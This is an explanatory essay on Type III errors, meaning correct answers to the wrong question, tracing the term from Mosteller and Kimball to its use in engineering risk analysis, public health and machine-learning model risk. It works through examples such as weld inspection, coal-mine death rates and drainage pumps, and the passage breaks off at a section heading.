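# Type III errors: answering the wrong question in engineering risk analysis and machine learning

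## What a Type III error is and where the term came from

A Type III error is a correct answer to the wrong question. The data are good and the calculation is right, but the analysis does not answer the question that the decision depends on. The name extends the statistical terms Type I error (a false alarm) and Type II error (a miss). Type III errors matter wherever one person frames an analysis and another acts on it, which covers most engineering risk analysis and most uses of machine learning. Since the 1940s, statisticians have used the name for several different mistakes, so readers have to check which one a writer means.

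### False alarms and misses

Suppose a plant inspects 1,000 pipeline welds with an ultrasonic probe, and 20 of them are cracked (in practice, nobody would know this number). The inspector starts by assuming that each weld is sound, an assumption statisticians call the null hypothesis. If the echo is strong enough, the inspector rejects that assumption and flags the weld.

| | Sound welds (980) | Cracked welds (20) |
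|---|---|---|
| Inspector flags the weld | 49 (Type I errors) | 18 |
| Inspector passes the weld | 931 | 2 (Type II errors) |

The 49 flagged welds with nothing wrong are Type I errors, because the inspector rejected a true null hypothesis. Their rate, usually written α, is 49/980, or 5%. The two cracked welds that passed are Type II errors, because the inspector failed to reject a false null hypothesis. Their rate, β, is 2/20, or 10%. If the inspector flags fainter echoes, misses fall and false alarms rise, but a better probe can reduce both. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the theory of this trade-off in papers from 1928 onwards and introduced the numbering. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *A Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, credit Neyman and Pearson with the phrase "first kind of error" and warn that controlling that kind alone does not make a test efficient.

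Suppose the pipe then bursts a metre from the nearest weld, where corrosion had thinned the wall. The decision was whether to run the line at full pressure for another year, which depended on the weakest point anywhere along it. The inspector instead asked, "Which welds have cracks?" A perfect probe, with α and β both zero, would have classified every weld correctly, but the pipe would still have burst. Both rates measure how accurately the inspector classifies welds, and neither accounts for the wall between them. The inspector's question was a misframed question, meaning one that the analyst works on but that differs from the one the decision depends on.

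### The rival third kinds

In 1947, F. N. David, who worked alongside Neyman and Pearson at University College London, jokingly made the first addition to the list of Type I and Type II errors. At the end of a paper on the power of statistical tests, she imagined critics accusing her of an error "of the third kind", choosing the test to suit the sample. This is a real fault, related to what is now called p-hacking, but she was not proposing a new category of error.

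Frederick Mosteller was, a year later. Mosteller (1948), in *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population*, wanted to decide whether one of *k* populations has slipped to the right of (has larger values than) the rest. His procedure takes the sample that holds the largest observation and counts how many observations in it, *r*, exceed everything in all the other samples. If the populations are in fact identical and the samples are large and of equal size, the chance of a count of *r* or more is about

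$$k^{1-r}.$$

The top observation has to belong to some sample, and each of the next *r* − 1 has about a one-in-*k* chance of belonging to the same one. With five populations and a count of three, the chance that the top three observations all belong to the same sample is about 1/25, or 4%, which is low enough for most people to reject the null hypothesis that all five populations are alike.

But suppose population 2 has slipped, and by chance sample 4 holds the top three values. The tester correctly rejects the null hypothesis but names the wrong population. Mosteller's third kind of error is this correct rejection for the wrong reason. It isn't a Type I error, because the null hypothesis was false, or a Type II error, because the tester rejected it. Given assumptions about the populations, one can compute how often it will happen.

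Nine years later, A. W. Kimball, a consulting statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, introduced the sense of the term that matters for safety work. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) defined the error as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem." He admitted that the definition was almost ludicrous, but described cases, mostly from his own experience, in which competent people had made the error without noticing.

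In the first, an engineer studying corrosion wanted the distribution of particle sizes in a material. He brought a busy statistician a list of 19 diameters, from 25.6 down to 0.7, explained that his method could not detect anything below 0.7, and asked how to estimate a mean and variance from a sample with its lower end cut off. The statistician gave him a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which was a good answer to that question. But the diameters were settings the engineer had chosen, not a sample. He had let particles settle in a liquid and measured, at a series of times, what percentage of them were larger than a diameter fixed by the time elapsed. The random quantities were these percentages, which he had not brought with him. The list shows that the diameters were chosen, since its ten smallest values run from 1.6 to 0.7 in even steps of 0.1, and the sizes of real particles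 would not be so evenly spaced. The right method was probit analysis, which fits percentages that rise or fall with a chosen setting.

Kimball's second case has more mathematics in it. A geneticist wanted to know whether neutrons cause mutations at a different rate per unit of dose than gamma rays do. His neutron beam carried about 7% gamma contamination, so he cut every neutron dose by 7% and asked a young statistician to compare the two slopes. The statistician did so. But the cut removed the gamma rays from the dose and left the mutations that they had caused in the count. If *w* is the full dose, *u* the proportion of mutations, and $b_g$ and $b_n$ the effects of gamma rays and neutrons, then

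$$u = a + b_g(0.07w) + b_n(0.93w).$$

Regressing *u* on the "corrected" dose 0.93*w* gives a slope of $b_n + (0.07/0.93)\,b_g$, which is the neutron effect plus about 7.5% of the gamma effect. The test correctly compared gamma rays with that mixture, but the geneticist had asked about neutrons alone. The solution was to fit both experiments together, using the same gamma effect for both.

The boundary of the category was unclear from the start. This second case could arguably be called a wrong answer to the right question, produced by a badly specified model. That depends on whether "the question" means what the geneticist said he wanted or what he literally handed over. Kimball's fourth case fits the category even less well, since he concedes that the statistician gave a right answer to the right problem, though a weaker one than the data allowed.

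Kimball attributed the errors to poor communication between consultant and client, and mostly blamed the consultant for not asking. He wanted statistics students to serve a kind of internship, as doctors do. He also remarked that the only errors of the third kind anyone hears about are the ones somebody corrected. The engineer came back because one of his computed figures fell outside the range of a table in the reprint. If it had fallen within the range, he would have had his mean and variance, and no one would have known about the error. We therefore can't estimate how common the error is from a collection of cases like Kimball's, and the same caution applies to any collection of disasters.

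In 1960, Henry Kaiser returned the phrase to a meaning closer to Mosteller's. A two-sided test checks only whether two quantities differ. Researchers who find a difference naturally go on to say which quantity is larger, and they can get this backwards. Kaiser called this mistake an error of the third kind and gave it the letter γ, to follow α and β.

In 1968, the Harvard economist Howard Raiffa described how he too had fallen into the trap of working on the wrong problem, which is a Type III error in Kimball's sense. He wrongly credited the idea to John Tukey. He also jokingly suggested a fourth kind of error, solving the right problem too late. A safety study that arrives after the design freeze would be an example.

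By then the idea was moving from statistics into management. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a paper in *Management Science*, already used "errors of the third kind" for solving the wrong decision problem, and proposed structured argument between opposing views as the way to reduce them. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, then gave the definition that management writers mostly cite, the probability of having solved the wrong problem when one should have solved the right one. They extended it to choosing the wrong representation of a problem, so the error no longer requires a client to miscommunicate with a consultant, as in Kimball's account. An engineer working alone who draws the system as a diagram of pumps and valves has already determined which failures can appear in the answer.

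Calling it a probability is less convincing. In the weld example, 5% clearly means that the inspector flags one in twenty sound welds. To say there is a 5% chance of having solved the wrong problem, one would need a population of problems and an independent way to tell which ones are right. It isn't obvious where either would come from, though Bea, Mitroff and colleagues later tried to write down a formula in *A New Approach to Risk*.

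### Which sense survives

None of these uses became standard. *Statistical Conclusion Validity*, a paper on threats to the soundness of significance tests, mentions another use, for a result that has no practical importance and is statistically significant only because the sample is huge. Other writers have proposed Type IV errors, and one pair claimed in 2003 to have found eight further kinds of error.

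Kaiser's directional sense is probably the most common among working statisticians. Heinzl and Waldhoer (2012), in *Relevance of the type III error in epidemiological maps*, studied it in maps of infant mortality in Austria. A district with few expected deaths can appear on the wrong side of the average, and smoothing the map across neighbouring districts may make this more likely. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, computed over 500 million p-values from simulated comparisons between search systems. They found wrong-direction conclusions in up to 2% of tests when the set of queries was small or the measure of search quality was coarse. They define the error as a wrong direction but also describe it as rejecting the null hypothesis "for the wrong reason", which combines Kaiser's meaning with Mosteller's wording.

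*Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference* (Davidov, February 2026) uses a definition somewhere in between. Davidov counts it as a Type III error when a test rejects the null hypothesis although neither the null nor the alternative is true, and notes that some fields call such errors directional. For example, a test of a treatment with two outcomes might have the null hypothesis that the treatment changes neither, and the alternative that it improves at least one and worsens none. If the treatment actually improves the first and worsens the second, both hypotheses are false. Davidov shows that the standard test will still reject the null hypothesis, with a probability that approaches one as the data grow, and a naive reader will conclude that the treatment helps without worsening either outcome. He proposes first testing whether the data are compatible with either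 hypothesis.

Unlike Kaiser's example, that last one resembles Kimball's error. Kaiser's researcher asked the right question but got the wrong answer, which a larger sample will usually correct. Because Davidov's researcher considered only two options when the truth was a third, a larger sample makes the mistake certain. Similarly, more data and better instruments don't correct a misframed question, and they make its answer look more trustworthy. Kimball's sense is therefore the useful one for risk analysis and machine learning, and from here on "Type III error" means a correct answer to a question other than the one the decision depends on.

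Kimball's account needs one amendment. He writes as if the client always has a right problem, which a patient consultant could get out of him. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, takes up the same definition and shows that sometimes the client has no definite question yet. In his example two researchers compare the fuel efficiency of two types of car, with two cars of each type:

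| | Type 1 cars | Average | Type 2 cars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per gallon | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 2 and 2 | 2.0 |
| Gallons per mile | 1 and 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

The English researcher averages miles per gallon and prefers type 1, while the French researcher averages gallons per mile and prefers type 2. They have the same four cars, and both calculations are correct. Which type is more efficient depends on what the cars are for. If the driver has a fixed journey to make, as drivers generally do, fuel per distance is the relevant measure and type 2 is better. More questions about the data would not have settled this, because nobody had specified the decision to be made.

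### Causes of cases and causes of rates

In public health, researchers can answer the wrong question even when the original question is clear, because the field's standard method addresses a different one. Schwartz and Carpenter (1999), in *The right answer for the wrong question*, describe research that sets out to explain why a problem is more common in one population than in another, or more common than it was twenty years earlier, but studies why some individuals within a population have the problem and others do not. They call this a Type III error and use homelessness, obesity and infant mortality as examples. The underlying distinction comes from earlier work by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who separated the causes of cases from the causes of incidence.

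Tsung-Hsueh Lu, a public health researcher in Taiwan, gives a similar example about workplace injuries in *International comparisons*. He imagines two countries under the same pressure from global trade. Country A lets safety standards decline until every workplace is unsafe, while Country B tightens them until every workplace is safe. Workers in both countries have the same mix of skill and recklessness.

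Suppose half the workers in each country are careless. In an unsafe workplace, a careless worker has a 4% chance of injury in a year and a careful one 2%, and safe workplaces divide both figures by ten. The injury rate is then 3% in country A and 0.3% in country B. A researcher who studies only workers in country A will correctly find that carelessness doubles the risk, but can't measure the effect of unsafe workplaces because everyone there works in one. If the ministry then trains every worker to be careful, the rate falls from 3% to 2%, whereas making the workplaces safe would have cut it to 0.3%.

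The result would be the same even if the study had included a million workers. Lu suggests that this may be one reason why some risk factors from traditional studies do not seem to work as targets for prevention, and wants researchers to compare countries instead. Doing so brings back the variation that a single country lacks, but it has drawbacks that Lu partly admits. Comparable data are hard to get, and a comparison of national safety laws in a UNICEF report on child injuries drew the criticism that Germany's laws did not differ much from those of less successful countries. Schwartz and Carpenter argue that the two sets of causes *may* be distinct, and that the harm from confusing them depends on how they relate. They do not claim that studies of individuals always mislead. If every country had the same workplaces and differed only in its workers, the study in country A would have given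 the ministry the right guidance.

### What a risk analysis and a supervised model compute

Engineers calculate risk, according to *A New Approach to Risk*, for two reasons: to rank hazards so that the likely and damaging ones get the most attention, and to judge whether a design is good enough. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a thinned pipe wall. The analyst lists the outcomes that could follow, gives each a probability $p_i$ and a consequence $c_i$ (deaths, say, or money), and adds up the products:

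$$R = \sum_i p_i c_i.$$

The total is the risk, the expected harm of the activity. An outcome that is not on the list adds nothing to it.

A supervised model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases. Each case has inputs $x_i$, such as a worker's age, training and workplace, and a recorded result $y_i$, such as whether the worker had an injury that year. The recorded result is the target variable. A loss function $\ell$ scores how far the model's prediction $f(x_i)$ lies from the record, and training searches for the $f$ with the lowest average score:

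$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Such a model, fitted to records from country A, will use carelessness to predict injury but not unsafe workplaces, because an input that never varies cannot lower the loss. The researcher found no effect of unsafe workplaces for the same reason. The loss function is also a choice, but Hand complained in 1994 that analysts too often adopt a fitting criterion by default, without considering whether it suits the problem. Squared error, a common default for numerical targets, penalises overestimating the thickness of a pipe wall by a millimetre as much as underestimating it by a millimetre, although only the overestimate leaves a weak pipe in service.

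## How a risk analysis fixes its question, and what the wrong one costs

A plant manager who worries that a pipe might burst can't calculate the risk until someone has chosen the decision that the answer will serve, the options to compare, the system boundary (what the analysis models and what it leaves out), the harm to count, the cases and conditions to cover, and the measure to report. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) argue in *Beyond the Triplet* that such choices come before any probability, and that probabilities can't settle them afterwards. The triplet is the standard set of questions in engineering risk analysis: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? An analyst can answer all three without saying whose losses count or where the system ends.

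### From a worry to a calculation

The decision should come first, because the other choices depend on it. Di Francesco (2025), in *Risk management in the era of data-centric engineering*, notes that organisations generally commission an analysis to support a decision, but the connection between the two is not always clear. He recommends drawing it as an influence diagram, with squares for decisions, circles for uncertain quantities, diamonds for costs, and arrows showing what affects what. For the worried manager, the square might represent the choice between full pressure, reduced pressure and a new pipe. A circle would represent the pipe's condition, and the diamonds would represent the price of each option and the cost of a burst. The diagram would make it clear that inspecting only the welds covers just part of the pipe's condition.

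An option that is missing from the diagram can't come out best. Di Francesco mentions that HS2, a British high-speed railway project, was criticized partly for a lack of attention to alternative transport plans. An accurate comparison of two railway routes can show a government which is better, but not whether to build a railway.

*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), shows why the system boundary matters. Storing a hazardous chemical in drums instead of in bulk reduces the risk to people off site, but increases it for the operators who have to change the drums. If the analyst counts only the neighbours, the change appears only to reduce risk. HSE wants the decision to include the added risk to the operators too, though only as far as the company controls it.

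Someone also has to choose which harm to assess. Troxell and colleagues point out that an analyst could treat a chemical store like this one as an explosion hazard, a threat to groundwater, a source of chronic exposure, or the possible start of a chain of failures at neighbouring plants. All four descriptions may be accurate, but each leads to a different list of outcomes. The analyst then has to say which cases and conditions the answer covers. A result for new pipes in a mild climate may not hold for old ones in the Arctic, and a test set may not match the conditions where a model is used.

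The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion even when everyone agrees on the data. Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, discusses accidental deaths in American coal mines, an example he takes from a 1982 book by Crouch and Wilson:

| | 1950 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per million tons of coal | 1.15 | 0.42 |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.81 |
| Coal mined (million tons) | 516 | 603 |
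| Miners working daily | 483,000 | 144,000 |

New machines let the mines produce slightly more coal with less than a third of the workforce. Deaths per ton therefore fell, but the danger to each remaining miner rose. A government deciding how to obtain a fixed amount of coal might reasonably look at deaths per ton. A regulator deciding how much protection a miner needs should look at deaths per miner, and would make a Type III error by using deaths per ton instead.

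Crouch and Wilson thought that a good analyst should present both results, deaths per ton and deaths per miner, and let the decision-maker choose. Laird replies that this assumes the analyst has thought of both, which the method of risk assessment does not ensure. An analyst can follow every professional standard and still lack the imagination to do so. Laird also objects to their describing deaths per ton as the national point of view and deaths per miner as the labour leader's, because this makes the distribution of risk look like a special interest. When people disagree in this way about whose harm matters, no single question is right for all of them, so a Type III error can only be defined relative to a stated decision.

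### A test, and a way to count the loss

An analysis asked the wrong question if a perfect answer to it would still have led to the wrong decision. The weld inspector with the perfect probe made this error, because the pipe still burst. An inspector with a poor probe who missed a crack on a line where only the welds could fail would have asked the right question, since a perfect answer would have saved the pipe.

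"Wrong" here means worse than another available option, given what people could know at the time, regardless of how things turned out. A misframed question can be harmless. If the pipe wall had been sound everywhere, the answer about the welds would have led to the right decision about the pressure.

There is no standard formula for the cost of a Type III error, so the following split is only a bookkeeping device, introduced here to keep two kinds of loss apart. Let $L(a)$ be the expected loss from option $a$ when we count everything the decision depends on, and let $a^*$ be the option with the lowest loss. Let $a_Q$ be the option that a perfect answer to the analysed question $Q$ would recommend, and $\hat a$ the option that the real analysis, with its limited data, does recommend. Then

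$$L(\hat a) - L(a^*) = \underbrace{\big[L(a_Q) - L(a^*)\big]}_{\text{misframing}} + \underbrace{\big[L(\hat a) - L(a_Q)\big]}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

The left side is the excess loss, or how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. The misframing part doesn't depend on the data, and it can't be negative because no option beats $a^*$. If the method eventually finds the right answer to $Q$, the estimation part vanishes as data accumulate, because $\hat a$ becomes $a_Q$.

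Suppose the ministry in Lu's country A, where workplaces are unsafe, can afford either training or safe workplaces, which cost the same, and it asks only how careless workers differ from careful ones. With a perfect answer, it would choose training, which leaves an injury rate of 2%. Safe workplaces would have brought the rate down to 0.3%, so the misframing part is 1.7 percentage points. If a small study fails to detect the effect of carelessness and the ministry does nothing, the rate stays at 3% and the estimation part adds another point. A study of a million workers would remove that one point but leave the 1.7, which is 17,000 injuries a year in a workforce of a million.

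The estimation part can also be negative. If a clerical mistake had led the researcher to blame the workplaces, the ministry would have made them safe, and the country would have been better off than with a more careful study.

Nobody knows $L$ completely outside invented examples, so the misframing part usually cannot be calculated. An analyst can instead compare a narrow question with a broader one that includes more of what the decision depends on. The best worked example comes from weld inspection.

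### Should this site use the model?

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to classify radiographs (X-ray images) of steel welds as showing no anomaly, cracking, porosity (trapped gas bubbles) or lack of penetration (weld metal that doesn't reach the joint's full depth). Earlier research had already shown that such a model can do this. Di Francesco and colleagues ask when a site should use one.

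Its confusion matrix, which compares the true state of each test weld with the model's output, looks like this:

| True state | Output: no anomaly | Output: cracking | Output: porosity | Output: lack of penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly (77) | 72 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Cracking (64) | 2 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Porosity (45) | 7 | 0 | 37 | 1 |
| Lack of penetration (60) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The model was right on 231 of 246 radiographs, or 94%. If the question is "Can the model classify welds?", the answer is yes.

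To find out whether a site should use it, Di Francesco and colleagues compare three strategies. In manual inspection, a human inspector examines every radiograph for £350 and, by assumption, never makes a mistake. In fully automated inspection, the site repairs whatever the model reports, and if the repair crew finds a different defect, the site pays for both repairs. In the hybrid strategy, the site sends a radiograph to the inspector only when the model reports cracking or lack of penetration, and otherwise acts on the model's output. The remaining costs are:

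| Defect | Repair | Average cost of a failure if the defect stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Cracking | £1,000 | £48,750 |
| Porosity | £500 | £9,750 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,000 | £97,500 |

The £97,500 is an average: roughly three quarters of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost about £50,000 each, while the rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average. The paper sets the failure cost at half of the £97,500 for cracking and a tenth of it for porosity.

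The quantity to minimise is the model risk, the expected harm from acting on a model's outputs. For a list of true states $s$ and outputs $o$, it is

$$R_m = \sum_s \Pr(s) \sum_o \Pr(o \mid s)\, I(s,o),$$

where $I(s,o)$ is the impact when the model gives output $o$ for a weld in state $s$. Benefits count as negative impacts. This is the ordinary formula for risk, with each pairing of a true state and an output as one of the outcomes. A test set informs only the middle factor, $\Pr(o \mid s)$. The share of welds in each state and the cost of each mistake come from the site, so two sites can test the same model, get the same confusion matrix, and rightly make different decisions. A model that nobody acts on has no model risk beyond what it cost to develop, however inaccurate it is.

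One might expect lack of penetration to be the easy case for automation, since the model got 60 out of 60 right. But 60 successes do not prove that the chance of a miss is zero. Di Francesco and colleagues start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible combination of error rates as equally plausible before the test. For the average error rates, this has the same effect as adding one imaginary radiograph to each of the four cells in a row. The row for lack of penetration then has 64 radiographs, of which 61 are correct and one is a defective weld that the model passes as sound. The expected cost of automated inspection for such a weld is

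$$\tfrac{61}{64}(3{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{64}(97{,}500) + \tfrac{1}{64}(4{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{64}(3{,}500) \approx £4{,}500.$$

The last two terms are the cost of the double repairs after the model mistakes the defect for cracking or porosity. Manual inspection is cheaper, at £350 + £3,000 = £3,350. More than £1,500 of the automated cost comes from a kind of miss that never happened in the test. With the same prior, the model would have to classify 271 such radiographs without a mistake before automation became cheaper for this defect.

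The published expected costs for all four states, rounded to the nearest pound, are:

| True state | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Manual inspection costs least for every kind of defect, and the hybrid costs least for sound welds, so the best choice depends on how many of the site's welds are sound. In the test set, only 77 of 246 welds (31%) were sound. With the test set's mix of welds, the average cost per weld is £1,433 for manual inspection, £2,391 for automated inspection and £2,503 for the hybrid, so a site with that mix should keep its inspector.

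Few sites would have so many bad welds. Suppose the three defects are equally common. Compared with manual inspection, the hybrid saves £306 on each sound weld and costs £1,666 more, on average, on each defective one. If $p$ is the share of sound welds, the hybrid is cheaper when

$$306\,p > 1{,}666\,(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 84.5%, the figure in the paper. (The published costs for porosity fit a matrix with 30 correct classifications instead of the 37 printed. With 37, the threshold is about 83.8%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.) At a site where 95% of welds are sound, the hybrid costs £217 per weld and manual inspection £425. Fully automated inspection is never the cheapest of the three under this assumption about defects. And if a site's welders improved from 80% sound welds to 90%, the site should switch from the inspector to the hybrid, even though nothing about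 the model had changed.

This example lets us calculate the cost of a misframed question. Suppose the managers of a site with the test set's mix ask only whether the model is accurate, learn that it is 94% accurate, and automate. If unlimited testing then showed that the true error rates were exactly those in the printed matrix, automated inspection would cost £1,759 per weld. This is less than £2,391 because the managers would no longer have to allow for misses that the test did not show. The misframing part of the loss is the £326 per weld that automated inspection would still cost over manual inspection. The estimation part is zero because the managers would have automated with or without the extra tests.

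Two assumptions behind these figures are questionable. The first is that the inspector is perfect, which Di Francesco and colleagues call unrealistic but chose as the hardest benchmark for the model to beat. If the inspector missed more than about 1.2% of the welds with lack of penetration, automated inspection would be cheaper for that defect. The second is that every missed defect leads to failure. If only one in ten did, automated inspection of a weld with lack of penetration would cost about £3,130, less than inspection by even a perfect inspector. Before relying on the ranking, a site would need to know how often its inspectors miss defects and how often missed defects lead to failure, and a larger set of labelled radiographs would not provide either number.

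### What more testing is worth

Testing costs money, and the value of information measures how much of it to buy. It is the expected cost of the best choice today minus the expected cost of the best choice after the new data arrive, averaged over what the data might show:

$$\text{VoI} = \min_m \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[R_m(\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\min_m \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid z}\big[R_m(\theta)\big]\Big].$$

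$\theta$ stands for the model's unknown error rates and $z$ for the results of further tests. Data that could not change the choice are worth nothing, however much uncertainty they remove. The value of further tests is about zero for sound welds, because the hybrid would remain the cheapest strategy under any likely test result. The value is highest for welds with lack of penetration. If more tests showed that the model missed fewer than roughly one such weld in 300, the site could save the inspector's fee.

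Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that perfect knowledge would be worth up to £5,107 for 100 radiographs with this defect. The figure looks too high. A recalculation that holds the failure cost at its average gives about £3,300, and the published figure fits only if the tests also reveal how much a failure would cost, which no test on radiographs could do. It is still true that a company should spend its testing budget where the results could change the decision, even if its uncertainty is greater elsewhere.

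But value of information can't reveal a term that is missing from the decision diagram, because both halves of the formula use the same options and the same list of costs. Suppose that one radiograph in 400 also shows damage to the pipe wall beside the weld, which an inspector would notice but the model has no category for. Suppose also that each damaged wall left unrepaired costs £97,500 more than a repair would have. Each radiograph that the inspector doesn't see then adds an expected cost of about £244. At the site with 95% sound welds, the hybrid keeps roughly 93% of radiographs from the inspector. This adds about £227 per weld, which is more than the hybrid's £208 advantage, so manual inspection is now the better choice. The value of information calculated from the original diagram would be unchanged, because the damaged walls appear in neither half of the formula.

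An objection to the result from someone who knows the plant may reveal a missing term. Di Francesco suggests treating such a disagreement as a sign that the diagram might lack an important factor, and amending the diagram if it does. He adds that the expert may instead be wrong, because the analysis has found a good strategy that seems counter-intuitive.

The paper uses value of information to decide when model risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This UK rule requires risk to be reduced until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The term goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a death after a road collapsed in a coal mine. According to Di Francesco, the court ruled that a risk assessment could show which roads needed strengthening.

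Di Francesco and colleagues say that model risk has reached ALARP when further verification would cost more than it gains. The regulator, HSE, has a stricter rule that a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. A site quoted £6,000 for tests worth £5,107 could refuse them under the paper's break-even rule, but it might have to pay under HSE's rule, at least if the benefit was avoided harm to people. HSE also requires more rigorous arguments where the initial risk is greater. Under either rule, though, the comparison covers only the risks and measures that somebody has listed.

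*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies ALARP to safety cases for the most advanced AI systems. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper addresses the problem that an existential catastrophe would seem to have infinite severity, so even a negligible chance of a deployment causing one would make the calculated risk infinite. ALARP alone doesn't seem to solve this. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability justifies any expense, so a developer can't use the rule to decide when to stop. Someone first has to choose a finite value for the harm. That choice is part of setting the question and can't be derived from the calculation.

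### Is it only specification error in hindsight?

A sceptic could say that Type III errors don't need their own name, because statisticians already use "specification error" for a model that omits a relevant variable or has the wrong form. For example, the site that asked about accuracy used a model of its decision that left out the costs and the share of sound welds. After any loss, someone can name what the model left out and say that the analyst asked the wrong question.

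The sceptic is formally right that any misframed question can be written as a model of the full decision with terms missing, so the two errors can't be separated mathematically. In practice, if a model is badly specified for the question it is meant to answer, its outputs usually drift away from the recorded outcomes, and someone who compares them will notice. A model that answers a misframed question well passes that comparison, so the weld classifier could score 94% every month while the site lost £326 on each weld.

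Bank regulators distinguish errors in a model from misuse of it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other American agencies, warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high model risk if a bank misapplies it. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI, but the warning applies to any model.

The distinction does not always hold, however. The regression by Kimball's geneticist would have fitted his data well, because the gamma contamination was always about 7% of the dose. An ordinary omitted variable can therefore be just as hard to detect as a misframed question. Cases like his will remain borderline, and in practice it matters little which of the two we call them.

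The charge of hindsight is easier to answer, because the test can be applied without an accident. A site can calculate the 84.5% threshold from its own costs before any weld fails, and can estimate its share of sound welds from a sample. The figures for deaths per miner and deaths per ton were both available to anyone who looked. The Federal Reserve says that effective model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. If a bank or a plant writes one down, a reviewer can compare it with the decision people actually use the model to make, while the model is still performing well.

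An analysis can also pass this test and still be followed by a failure. If a site has 1,000 welds, 95% of them sound, and follows the hybrid strategy, it should expect to leave about four defects in place, most of them porosity. A leak from one of them would not show that the site asked the wrong question, because the site compared the right costs and accepted a risk that was cheaper than the alternative.

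The objection still holds when nobody could have known about the missing term. If no inspector had ever seen damage beside a weld, and no reasonable search would have found it, calling the omission an error is only hindsight. A fair rule would blame the analyst only for what the test would have exposed with the knowledge that people had at the time, or could have obtained with little effort. This rule is hard to apply because investigators usually judge what was obvious after they have learned what went wrong.

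## A system boundary drawn too tightly

Suppose a town's drainage station has two pumps, either of which can handle a storm alone. Tests show that each pump fails in one storm in 100, independently of the other, so an engineer calculates that both will fail in one storm in 10,000. But a single operator has to switch on both pumps, and in one storm in 1,000 the access road floods before she can reach them. The engineer's calculation is correct for the pumps, but the station fails in about 11 storms in 10,000, which is 11 times as often. Even perfect pumps would only reduce that to 10 storms in 10,000.

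If the town wants to know whether the station is safe enough, the engineer has made a Type III error by leaving the operator and the road outside the system boundary. He probably had a sensible reason, since the manufacturer has data on pumps and nobody has data on operators and flooded roads. Safety engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system is built correctly, from validation, which checks that it is the right system for its purpose. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) applies the same distinction to systems with learned models. Testing the pumps again would be verification and would not reveal that the road floods.

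### The term that engineers leave out

*A New Approach to Risk*, by Robert Bea, Ian Mitroff and colleagues, claims that the vast majority of risk assessments contain an error of this kind. It divides the causes of failure into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic causes are those engineers traditionally study, such as natural variation and flaws in their technical models. Extrinsic causes are human, organisational and institutional, such as a breakdown of communication between the bodies that run a flood defence.

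Let $F_I$ be a failure from intrinsic causes, $F_E$ a failure from extrinsic causes, and $E$ the presence of extrinsic trouble. The paper starts from the probability that at least one kind of failure happens, $P(F_I \cup F_E)$, and expands it as

$$P(F) = P(F_I \mid E)P(E) + P(F_I \mid \text{not } E)P(\text{not } E) + P(F_E \mid E)P(E).$$

The first term covers technical failures while the organisation is in trouble, the second covers technical failures while it isn't, and the third covers failures the trouble causes directly. According to the paper, an analyst who leaves out the third term is solving the wrong problem.

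The formula has a mistake in it, which some invented numbers make visible. Suppose we have records for 1,000 years of operation at similar plants:

| | Years | Technical failure only | Organisational failure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation in trouble | 100 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Organisation not in trouble | 900 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A plant failed in 44 of these years, so the probability of failure is 4.4%. The formula's three terms are 20, 9 and 30 per thousand, which add up to 5.9%. It has counted the 15 years with both kinds of failure twice, because the probability of a union requires subtracting the overlap:

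$$P(F_I \cup F_E) = P(F_I) + P(F_E) - P(F_I \cap F_E).$$

The formula would work if every failure were labelled either technical or organisational, but not both. However, the paper argues that technical and human factors are so strongly coupled that it is almost impossible to separate them. If that is right, joint failures are common, and the formula is least accurate for the systems most important to the paper's argument. Even then, double counting can at most double the answer, and subtracting the overlap corrects it.

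The first two terms always add up to $P(F_I)$, which is 2.9% here, so a traditional analysis that uses failure rates from real plants already includes technical failures that bad management helped to cause. It misses only the 15 years in which the organisation failed and the equipment did not. If the rates come from well-run plants instead, the analysis gives 1%, less than a quarter of the true figure. The source of the failure rates therefore matters as much as the missing third term.

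The paper then proposes measuring the Type III error as the probability that an analyst's formula contains only the first two terms, but it doesn't derive this probability for any system. Once an assessment is finished, a reader can see whether it includes the third term. If a regulator read 50 assessments and found that 40 lacked the term, the omission rate would be 80%, but that wouldn't show how many of the 40 led to a wrong decision.

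### Where the factor of 100 comes from

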